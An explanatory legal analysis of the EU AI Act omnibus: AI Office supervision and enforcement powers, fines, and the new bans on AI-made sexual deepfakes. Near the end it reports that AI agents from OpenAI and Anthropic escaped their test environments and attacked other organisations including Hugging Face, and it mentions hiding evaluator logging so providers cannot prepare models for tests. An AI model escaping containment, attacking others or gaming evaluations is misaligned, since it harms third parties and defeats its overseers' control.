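Suppose a US model maker sells a tool, built on its own model, that ranks job applicants. Its EU representative is in Ireland, and an employer in Portugal uses the tool. Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the AI Office will supervise the model maker's compliance with them, and a Portuguese authority will supervise the employer's.

The model maker can assess this tool itself, but some other systems, particularly in biometrics, will need an outside assessment. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment if it supervises the system. The provider applies to the Commission, which must give the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. The provider no longer seems free to choose the notified body, so it cannot look for a lenient one. Few systems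 are likely to take this route, because most outside assessments concern Annex I products, which stay with national authorities unless they are part of a designated service.

Suppose the tool systematically rejects applicants with disabilities, in breach of discrimination law. This could be a serious incident, which the provider of a high-risk system must report, normally to the authority in the country where it happened. Under Article 75(1a), the model maker reports instead to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. Here that is Ireland, although the rejected applicants are in Portugal. The AI Office can also inform the Portuguese authority, and probably would, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to.

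The Portuguese authority may also hear about the problem from an applicant. It cannot investigate the model maker on its own initiative, but under Article 75(2a) it can ask the AI Office to do so. The authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, and its request must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions concerned, and explain the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months.

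The deadline is only for deciding whether to act. If the AI Office takes the case, it must report major developments, but it has no deadline for finishing. If it refuses, it must give its reasons, and the article provides no way for the Portuguese authority to challenge them. Article 75a(2) also lets national authorities send requests, and requires only a "reason to suspect" a breach. An authority with little evidence could rely on that wording, though it might then lose the right to a reply within four months.

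Requests under Article 75(2a) have to go through the country's single point of contact for the AI Act. Governments should have named these contacts by August 2025, but only eight had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. More may have done so since. The applicant does not need this channel, because anyone can complain directly to the AI Office about a system it supervises. The Commission has opened an online tool for such complaints.

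Before the AI Office restricts the tool or takes it off the market, it must notify the authorities of the countries affected, which can object but cannot veto the decision. National authorities must also help the AI Office with its work, including inspections. If the employer were a Portuguese ministry, the AI Office would need the Portuguese authority's help to access the ministry's data.

The AI Office also helps national authorities investigate systems built on another company's model. Under a rule dating from 2024, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

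### Equality bodies and other rights authorities

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights have their own power under Article 77 to obtain documents about AI systems if they need them for their work. For instance, an equality body could use the hiring tool's technical documentation to see whether the provider had tested the tool for bias against people with disabilities.

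Under the 2024 text, such a body could ask for the documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The Commission proposed that these requests go through the market surveillance authority instead, and Parliament and the Council agreed. The authority must provide the documents, if necessary by getting them from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

The obvious objection is that this adds an intermediary, the market surveillance authority, which may have few staff and other priorities. The article sets no deadline in days. A rights body also becomes less independent if it has to reveal what it is investigating before it can see a document, which could be especially awkward if the body suspects that the authority itself overlooked the problem.

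Article 77 does not replace rights bodies' other powers. According to recital 36, they can still ask companies for information directly if another EU or national law allows it. A data protection authority, for example, can use its powers under the GDPR. This safeguard is much less useful to an equality body that has few investigative powers under national law.

Rights bodies also gain broader access to information. Their 2024 power covered documents about high-risk systems in Annex III. The new power isn't limited to those systems and covers other information as well as documents, all of which must be provided in a machine-readable format. An authority with the power to demand documents must now do so on the rights body's behalf, so a small equality body no longer has to persuade a foreign software company to respond. If the documents don't settle whether a high-risk system has violated someone's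 rights, the body can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

The article does not specify which authority should receive the request when a system is under the AI Office. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for those systems, so the Portuguese equality body should probably write to it. A national authority would have few documents about the model maker to pass on.

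### Is it better to supervise these systems from Brussels?

Central supervision makes most sense for products like chatbots, which work much the same way in every country. Without it, 27 national authorities could each examine the same chatbot and reach different conclusions about, for example, whether it makes clear enough that users are dealing with AI. A company would have to respond to all of them, and the least demanding authority might attract the most providers. The AI Office also knows things about the underlying models that a national authority could not easily find out. The slow appointment of contact points suggests that some countries would not have been ready to supervise these products.

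The disadvantage is that the AI Office is further from the people an AI system affects. A Portuguese authority can read complaints in Portuguese, knows how local employers recruit and can talk to those people. The AI Office has to choose among problems from the whole EU, so it may not prioritise a hiring tool that harms a few hundred people in one country. A national authority that disagrees can only send another request or look at how local companies use the tool.

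Critics can also question the Commission's independence. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. The AI Office belongs to the EU's executive, which also negotiates trade with other governments and wants Europe to adopt more AI. According to the European Commission, the AI Office also runs the AI Pact with businesses and may run a sandbox for companies it supervises. Uuk, citing the New York Times, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by September 2026 whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. That decision was about future rules, but the same concerns could make the Commission hesitate to enforce existing ones against American companies.

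National authorities also face political pressure, particularly in countries where a large technology company employs thousands of people. The Commission is less dependent on any single employer and has been willing to investigate Grok and designate ChatGPT. A separate EU agency would have been more independent than the AI Office but would have taken years to set up. The omnibus gives the AI Office no new guarantee of independence from the rest of the Commission.

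### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The European Commission estimated in its proposal that the new tasks, including the EU-level sandbox, would require 53 full-time posts. It planned to fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, which left 38 to recruit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people, the same number, but did not connect the expansion to the Commission's estimate.

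The published figures for current staff are not entirely consistent:

- The whole office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission answer to a member of Parliament in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
- The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
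- The two units responsible for enforcement had 71 staff together and expected about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

One of the two enforcement units deals with the risks of advanced models. If it is the unit with 36 to 40 staff, the other has about 31 to 35 people for regulation and compliance. That is not many to cover chatbots, AI in every very large platform and, from December 2027, high-risk systems built on their providers' own models. The AI Office can share work with national authorities and appoint outside experts. A limited number of companies have their own general-purpose models, but a single popular chatbot can produce complaints from all over the EU.

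The same people at the AI Office will have to divide their attention between models and systems. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, went to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, had already complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

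Recruitment has been difficult too. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two AI Office employees had left that year for the UK's AI Security Institute, which started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The budgets pay for different work, because the UK institute does research and does not enforce a law like the AI Act, but both organisations want many of the same specialists. National authorities also need these specialists, and can consult the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 69 now ensures that any fee the authorities pay is at the same rate as the Commission's.

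Parliament and the Council responded to worries about staffing with Article 64(3), which requires the AI Office to receive adequate resources. The duty is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual negotiations over the EU budget. Under Recital 29, the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts that the Commission advertised for the two enforcement units in 2026 were contract positions.

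## What can the AI Office do when it suspects a breach?

The AI Office can demand information from a company, inspect its offices in the EU, order it to change or withdraw an AI system, and impose fines. The Commission had proposed to settle the details later, in secondary rules, but Parliament and the Council wrote the details into the Act as Articles 75a to 75d, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These articles cover only the systems the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1). The Office has separate powers over general-purpose models.

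### Why the powers are in the Act itself

The European Commission's proposal would have given the AI Office, in general terms, the powers of a market surveillance authority. The Commission would then have adopted an implementing act, without a vote in Parliament, to define those powers, the procedures for using them and the AI Office's ability to impose fines within the ceilings in Article 99.

Until the implementing act was ready, companies would not have known whether officials could search their offices, or how they could defend themselves against an accusation. A company could also have challenged the first fine in court, because an implementing act is a weak legal basis for searches and for fines of hundreds of millions of euros. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, and the EU courts expect legislators to make the essential choices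 themselves.

According to recital 33 of the adopted text, the AI Office keeps the general powers of a market surveillance authority but cannot use them to get around the conditions in the new articles. For example, it cannot avoid the rules on requests for information by relying on a more general power to demand documents.

The disadvantage is that mistakes are now harder to correct. The Commission could have amended its own implementing act fairly quickly, but Parliament and the Council must amend the Act itself to fix the several badly worded sentences in Articles 75a to 75d.

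### Asking for information

Suppose a model maker with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion sells a phone assistant, built on its own model, that takes bookings for restaurants. The assistant sounds human, and callers complain that they weren't told they were talking to a machine. Article 50 has required providers to make sure people are told this since August 2026, unless it is obvious.

The AI Office might hear of a suspected breach from a caller, a national authority or an employee. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched separate tools for whistleblowers and complaints. It can use its powers without first opening an investigation, so it would probably begin by asking the company for information.

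The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the information must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office asks by decision, the company has to answer, though it can ask the Court of Justice of the EU to review the decision. In both cases, the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants and set a deadline.

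The text is inconsistent about when a company can be fined for an incomplete answer. Article 75a(3) mentions such fines only when the AI Office requests information by decision, but Article 75c(4) seems to allow them for any request. A company that answers only part of a simple request should therefore state clearly what it has left out.

The AI Office can also order the company to give it access to the assistant, explain how it works and keep any data or documents that may be relevant. In this case it would want to see the instructions that tell the assistant how to introduce itself. The EU's general market surveillance law lets authorities acquire products under a cover identity, so officials could presumably subscribe to the assistant by posing as restaurant owners.

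### Inspections and national judges

If documents are not enough, the AI Office can inspect the company remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. They must first inform the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its representative is based. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help and can ask the police to assist. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf.

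The right to enter premises applies only inside the EU. If a model maker has a sales office in Dublin but keeps its engineers and computers in California, inspecting the Dublin office might reveal little. Remote access and orders to hand over documents are likely to be more useful in that case.

In some countries, officials need a judge's permission to search business premises. Under Article 75a(4), the judge checks that the search would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company is involved. But the judge cannot demand information from the AI Office's file or decide whether the search is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

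EU competition law divides the work in much the same way. This division keeps national courts from applying different standards to the same investigation. It also means a company may get a full review only after officials have copied its files.

### From investigation to decision

The AI Office can open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It must notify the company, but Articles 75a to 75d do not require it to tell the public.

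Once the investigation is open, the company can offer commitments. The maker of the phone assistant might promise to tell callers clearly, at the start of every call, that they are talking to an AI system, and to send test results to the AI Office every month. If the AI Office accepts, it makes the promises binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action. Callers get a solution sooner, and the company avoids a finding that it broke the law.

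Commitments suit problems with an obvious remedy, but they are riskier for products that change every few months, because a commitment about one version of an assistant might barely apply to the next. Article 75b therefore lets the AI Office reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Without commitments, the AI Office has to send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering before it can establish a breach. The new articles set no minimum time for a reply, but they refer to the procedural rights in the general market surveillance law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts.

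The company can also see the AI Office's file, on terms that the two sides negotiate. If they disagree, the AI Office sets the terms. The company has no right to see confidential information, internal documents or letters between the AI Office and national authorities. If the case began with a request from a Portuguese authority, the company may never see that request. However, the AI Office can disclose whatever it needs to prove the breach.

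Under Article 75d(3), the Commission may adopt an implementing act on how access to the file works in practice. It is unclear whether the Commission has started work on one. The rules it has adopted on access to the file in cases about general-purpose models do not apply to cases about AI systems, but they would be an obvious template.

If the AI Office concludes that the company has broken the law, it adopts a decision and orders the company to comply within a reasonable period. It can also fine the company and restrict, withdraw or recall the system. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case. It must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and closures, including the company's name and any penalty.

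### How large are the fines?

The AI Office uses the three levels of fines in Article 99, with the lower ceilings for SMEs and SMCs described earlier. The last column shows the maximum fine for the example company.

| Breach | Ceiling | With €10 billion in turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| Any other provision, a decision of the AI Office or a binding commitment | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
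| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |

A phone assistant that doesn't disclose that it is an AI falls in the second row. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) gives the same maximum fine for breaches of Article 50 in general.

The maximum fine for refusing to answer a binding request is three times the maximum for answering it falsely, because a refusal counts as disobeying a decision. The AI Office could argue that a false answer also disobeys the decision.

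The AI Office can fine a company for a past breach. It can also impose periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of delay, to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a binding request, carry out an order or keep a binding commitment.

The daily limit is 5% of average daily turnover. For the company in the example, the calculation is:

- average daily turnover: €10 billion ÷ 365 = about €27.4 million
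- maximum penalty per day: 5% of €27.4 million = about €1.37 million.

If the company hands over documents 30 days late, it could owe about €41 million. After 219 days, the payments could exceed the €300 million maximum fine for an ordinary breach.

This is the sensible way to read the limit, but the wording is ambiguous. The payments may not exceed "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. If "average daily" does not apply to turnover, the limit for this company would be €500 million a day, and 20 days of delay would cost it a full year's turnover. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because the payments also have to be proportionate. The word "income" is also unclear. If it meant profit, a company that was losing money could argue that its limit was zero. Parliament and the Council seem to have taken the phrase from the DSA without clarifying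 it.

### Heavier fines than under national supervision

Article 99(4) lists the duties covered by the 3% ceiling. Article 99(1) leaves the penalties for duties not on the list to each country. Under Article 75c(4), however, the AI Office can impose fines up to the same ceiling for a breach of any provision that applies to the company, whether or not it is on the list.

For example, Article 4, which covers AI literacy, is not on the list. Suppose two companies, each with a turnover of €10 billion, sell similar writing tools and do nothing to support AI literacy among their staff. One trained its own model, so the AI Office can fine it up to €300 million. The other uses another company's model, so a national authority supervises it, and the maximum fine depends on national law and may be far lower. Some countries may not provide for a fine at all. The duty to register a system that a provider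 considers exempt from the high-risk rules seems to create the same difference.

The AI Office has a practical need for the broader power because it has no national law to use, whereas a national authority can apply its own country's penalties to duties that are not on the list. Without Article 75c(4), the Office might have been able to establish some breaches but not punish them. Still, Parliament and the Council could have set a lower maximum penalty for minor duties, instead of one that depends on who made the model.

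The difference will probably be smaller in practice. The AI Office has to consider how serious a breach and its consequences are, and a fine anywhere near €300 million for missing training would be hard to defend in court.

### Courts, costs and time limits

A company can challenge a fine or a periodic penalty before the Court of Justice of the EU, normally starting in the General Court. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can replace the AI Office's figure with their own, including a higher one. This gives a company a reason to hesitate before challenging a moderate fine.

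Fines go into the general EU budget, so the AI Office does not profit from them directly. But it can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of supervision and enforcement work on that breach, including staff and technical resources. These costs would matter little to a company with a turnover of €10 billion. But a 12-person start-up with its own language model and a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000 for an ordinary breach, and a few months of work by two specialists could cost more than that. The Act caps fines for small companies but not these costs. The AI Office does not have to reclaim them, so it could spare small companies.

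The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. If the company fixed the phone assistant on 1 March 2027, the AI Office would have until about 1 March 2032. Once its decision to impose the fine becomes final, it has another five years to collect the money.

Some steps in an investigation will interrupt these periods, but Article 75c(8) leaves it to the implementing act on access to the file to specify which. This is another drafting problem, because Article 75d(3) says only that the Commission "may" adopt such an act and does not list time limits among its subjects. Until the Commission adopts one, a company cannot be sure whether a request for information restarts the five years.

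### Separate powers over general-purpose models

If the AI Office suspects that a company has broken the rules for general-purpose models, it uses a different set of powers. These date from the 2024 text, but the AI Office could not use them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), they include requesting documents, getting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring measures to reduce risks and imposing fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure.

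| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Articles 75a to 75d | Articles 91 to 93 and 101, and the implementing regulation |
| On-site inspections | Yes | No specific power |
| Highest possible fine | €35 million or 7% | €15 million or 3% |
| Periodic penalty payments | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | None in Article 101 |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | No minimum in the new articles | At least 21 days |
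| Urgent measures before a formal case | Only under general market surveillance powers | Yes, with specific conditions |
| Time limit for fines | Five years, with no rules yet on interruptions | Five years, restarting after certain steps, normally up to ten in total |

The AI Office has stronger powers to inspect a provider's models than its offices. It can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This should make it harder for the provider to learn which tests the AI Office runs and prepare the model for them.

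In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of a breach, but there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The rules on access to the file are also stricter for models. The company gets the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not pass on what they read. The company's written reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes.

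The same company can face both kinds of case. If the phone assistant also revealed a serious security weakness in the underlying model, the AI Office could investigate the assistant under Article 75a and the model under Articles 91 to 93. It could use information from the first investigation in the second, because Article 75a(8) allows any use of that information under the AI Act.

### No formal cases yet

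By early December 2026, no investigation under Article 75a seemed to have become public, though the AI Office can open one without announcing it. The Commission's best-known investigation of a chatbot is the one into Grok on X, which it opened in January 2026 under the DSA rather than the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) points out.

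The AI Office has been more visibly active on models, but had not opened formal proceedings there either. Its simple requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

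The most likely first cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from both companies escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk.

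*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The cases would fall under the rules for models, so the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover.

The incidents would also raise a difficult legal question, because they happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc writes that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that legal experts have doubted whether the Act covers this. The Commission's case would be stronger if it could show that models already on the EU market had the same weaknesses.

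## What was decided on sexual deepfakes and on marking AI-made content?

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate material of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed neither ban. Older generative AI systems were given extra time to start marking their output as AI-made, but this also ended on 2 December, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

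### How the bans got into a simplification law

The 2024 text dealt with deepfakes (realistic AI-made or altered images, video or audio) mainly through transparency rules. An app that "undressed" people in photos would have had to mark its output as artificial, but the Act did not specifically ban such apps.

In January 2026, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok spread on the social network X. X announced changes, but these did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which cites Politico. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act, while the Commission said only that it was "looking into the matter". Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that 61 privacy regulators from around the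 world issued a joint statement in which they blamed image and video generators built into social media and expressed particular concern about children.

In the Council, Spain proposed adding a ban to the omnibus. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects comments governments sent by late February, shows support for the aim but some unease about the method. Belgium did not want the ban to delay the rest of the law. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended effects, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Finland opposed adding any new bans, arguing that they would make the law less predictable and push its adoption closer to August.

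The Council and Parliament nevertheless both included sexual deepfakes in their negotiating positions. Finland was right that time would be short, but the bans did not cause the later breakdown in the talks. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the omnibus through Parliament, told Euronews that people saw a "lacuna" in the law on deepfakes and an opportunity to fill it with the omnibus.

A ban is odd in a law meant to reduce burdens. In recital 11, the European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that it clarifies what providers and deployers must do and so addresses "implementation challenges". Timing is the more convincing reason, because the omnibus was already going through both institutions and a separate amendment would have had to start from the beginning. Parliament and the Council settled the wording within about four months of the scandal, which left several important terms vague.

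### What the bans cover

The first ban, in Article 5(1)(ba), covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the generation or manipulation itself has the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", so agreeing to pose for a photograph does not count as consent to an AI-altered version of it.

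According to recital 12, material counts as "realistic" if it credibly depicts someone's face, voice or body, even if the setting is absurd or the body does not fully match the real one. The ban does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

The second ban, in Article 5(1)(bb), covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law already defines it, including wholly synthetic material. It applies whether or not anyone can identify a real child, and regardless of consent.

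| Material | Banned? |
|---|---|
| Realistic intimate image of an identifiable adult, without explicit consent | Yes |
| The same image, with that person's explicit consent | No |
| Realistic image of an identifiable adult with intimate parts covered and no sexually explicit activity | No |
| Realistic nude image of an adult whom nobody can identify | No |
| Existing intimate image of an adult with only the contrast or background changed | No |
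| Existing intimate image of an adult altered to show more, without explicit consent | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic | Yes, unless a defence under national law applies |

As the third row shows, the new ban does not cover a fake picture of a colleague in underwear, even though such a picture can be humiliating and the colleague may be able to sue over it.

Recital 12 also allows virtual try-on tools for clothing and medical software that simulates anatomy, provided that intimate parts stay covered or the person explicitly consents. In exceptional cases, such as an emergency, doctors can use such systems without consent to diagnose or treat a patient who is unable to give it.

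For child sexual abuse material, the only exception is a "without right" defence under national law. According to recital 13, this defence can cover police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, a developer has to check the rules in each country where it tests. Testing safeguards against sexual deepfakes of adults is easier, since a developer can work with consenting adults.

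### When a provider or a user breaks the law

Article 5(1a) limits both bans. A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make the banned material.
- The system's design, training or functions make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

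In the second situation, an authority has to show that the result was foreseeable and reproducible, and that the safeguards were inadequate. A single image that nobody can reproduce should not be enough. The Act also does not forbid companies from developing a model that is capable of making such material.

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, restrict how customers may use the system, look for signs of abuse, and let people report problems. It doesn't have to use all of these, but its safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

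Whether a deployer breaks the law depends on its purpose. An advertising agency breaks the law if it deliberately uses an image tool to make banned material of an actor, even if the tool is lawful and the agency had to get around its filters. It does not break the law if it uses a badly protected tool for ordinary advertisements, or if the tool produces a banned image by accident.

The ban on use applies only to deployers, which means professional users. It does not cover a teenager who uses an app to make a fake image of a classmate. Authorities can use the AI Act against the company that supplied the app, but they can act against the teenager only under other laws.

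### Three kinds of system

A website that invites visitors to upload a photo of any clothed person and returns a fake nude is the easiest case, because its design and advertising make its purpose clear. Terms of use that limit customers to photos of themselves would not help the site much, since marketing also counts towards a system's intended purpose. A box that customers tick to confirm they have consent would not help much either. Under recital 12, a company that wants to sell a lawful tool for intimate images should be able to collect the depicted person's consent reliably and prove it, in compliance with the GDPR.

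A general image service with filters is harder to judge, because the company does not intend it to make banned material but can foresee that some users will try. If the filters stop ordinary attempts and the company quickly blocks new ways around them, it probably complies. If one wording gets past the filters every time and the company leaves it working for months after the first complaint, the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and the company has failed to correct known misuse. The company's safeguards must also cover every route to the same model. X's changes in January left out Grok's built-in assistant, and a gap like that could now make safeguards inadequate.

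An open-weight image model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot watch what people do with it or block their accounts, and a filter that runs alongside the model is easy to switch off. Much therefore depends on what counts as "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on a large new collection of images probably counts, while deleting one line of code to disable a filter probably does not. Small add-on files fall in between, because making one takes some skill but using one may take only a few clicks.

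The developer's best protection is to build safeguards into the model, for example by removing sexual images from the training data. Recital 12 says corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. The developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, but it can fix the next version and stop distributing the old one. If someone else adapts the model specifically to make banned material and publishes the result as a working tool, that person becomes a provider with a banned purpose.

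The developer might also argue that it has released only a model, whereas Article 5 bans AI *systems*. Under the 2024 text, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. This argument is plausible for a bare file of parameters, but much weaker for a package that people can install and use immediately. The reference to open-source releases suggests that Parliament and the Council expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

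### How reliable must the safeguards be?

Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned material. Recital 12 also allows measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material, which matters because no filter is perfect.

Suppose an image service receives 50 million requests a month, of which 100,000 seek banned material. Its filters stop 99.9% of those, so 100 get through. They also wrongly block 0.2% of the other 49.9 million requests, or about 100,000. The company could make the filters stricter, but it would then block even more lawful requests.

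| Monthly requests | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| For banned material | 100,000 | 99,900 | 100 |
| For other material | 49,900,000 | 99,800 | 49,800,200 |

To decide whether the company "reliably prevents" such images, an authority would probably ask whether competitors do clearly better, whether the 100 failures follow a pattern the company could have fixed, and how quickly it reacts. If the standard meant never failing, no general image service could comply, and the words "reasonable and adequate" would have little purpose. But 100 images can still mean 100 victims, so the company could not point to its success rate and ignore complaints.

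The standard will also rise over time. Filters that match the state of the art in December 2026 may not do so two years later, so a company needs to test its system more than once. Because the measures must "demonstrably" work, it should keep its test results and a record of how it handled reports.

The flexible test seems preferable to requiring specific measures, such as a ban on sexual images in training data, as long as companies can find out what the test requires. Specific measures would have been easier to check, but they would have become outdated and made lawful medical and artistic uses harder. On 2 December, the Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The bans therefore began to apply before the guidance was final.

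### Overlap with criminal law

Making or sharing the banned material can also be a crime. Recital 15 allows prosecutions alongside the AI Act, subject to the existing rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. That rule matters if a country's penalties under the AI Act are severe enough to count as criminal. Fining the company that runs an app and imprisoning a customer who shares its images would not break the rule, because they are punished for different acts.

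Slovenia's worry about duplication was reasonable, but criminal law mostly punishes someone after an image exists, whereas the AI Act lets authorities remove the tool before anyone uses it, without first having to find a victim.

The overlapping rules also leave gaps. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires governments to criminalise making and then publicly sharing sexual deepfakes, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Governments have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law, and it does not require them to punish someone who makes an image but doesn't share it. In some countries, a private person who does this may break neither criminal law nor the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes the European and national rules as poorly coordinated and says that Germany lacks an adequate legal framework.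 Victims can still use national laws on privacy, dignity and the right to one's own image, which recital 16 does not affect.

### Free expression

Recital 14 acknowledges that the bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. It defends them as narrow because the first ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and because providers of general tools need only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

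The ban has no exception for satire or art. Artists can still draw a cartoon of a naked politician, but they cannot professionally use AI to make a photorealistic version, however obvious the joke. This seems defensible, because a caption explaining the joke can be lost when someone copies the image, and satirists have other ways to ridicule a politician.

Overblocking is a more practical concern. A filter can often detect nudity, but not whether the person consented. The safest choice for a company is to refuse all nudity, including lawful art and health education. The Act does not require this, but a company risks a fine for blocking too little, but not for blocking too much.

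In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but asked legislators to design it carefully so that it would not cover legitimate uses. They added that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and have a "silencing effect" that limits women's part in democratic life. The absence of a ban can therefore restrict expression too, for example if a local councillor stops speaking in public because of fake images.

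### The first days of the bans

The bans had little visible effect on the day they began. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible in the EU that afternoon. The finding comes from research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. According to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

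Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, since an authority has to identify the operator and hear its side before imposing a fine. But companies and authorities had known the start date since July, and the sites were not hard to find.

A national authority supervises a nudifier site that rents its model from another company. People can complain to that authority and, according to the European Commission, can also rely on the bans directly in court. For a small site, an order to shut down is a greater threat than the fine, but the order will be hard to enforce if the operator is anonymous or has no assets in the EU.

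For this reason, the services that lead people to the apps may matter as much as the apps. On 2 December, the Commission used the DSA to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on whether nudifier apps were available or spreading on their services, and what they had done to prevent this. It did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains why both laws are necessary. The DSA can deal with an AI tool inside a large platform, such as Grok on X, but not with a standalone app outside its scope. The AI Act covers such apps, and the DSA can be used to make them harder to find.

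NewsIreland.EU expects Ireland's AI Office, then only five months old, to take a leading role because Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its role will probably be smaller, since the Commission supervises both the AI in very large platforms and the model makers' own chatbots.

### Marking AI-made content

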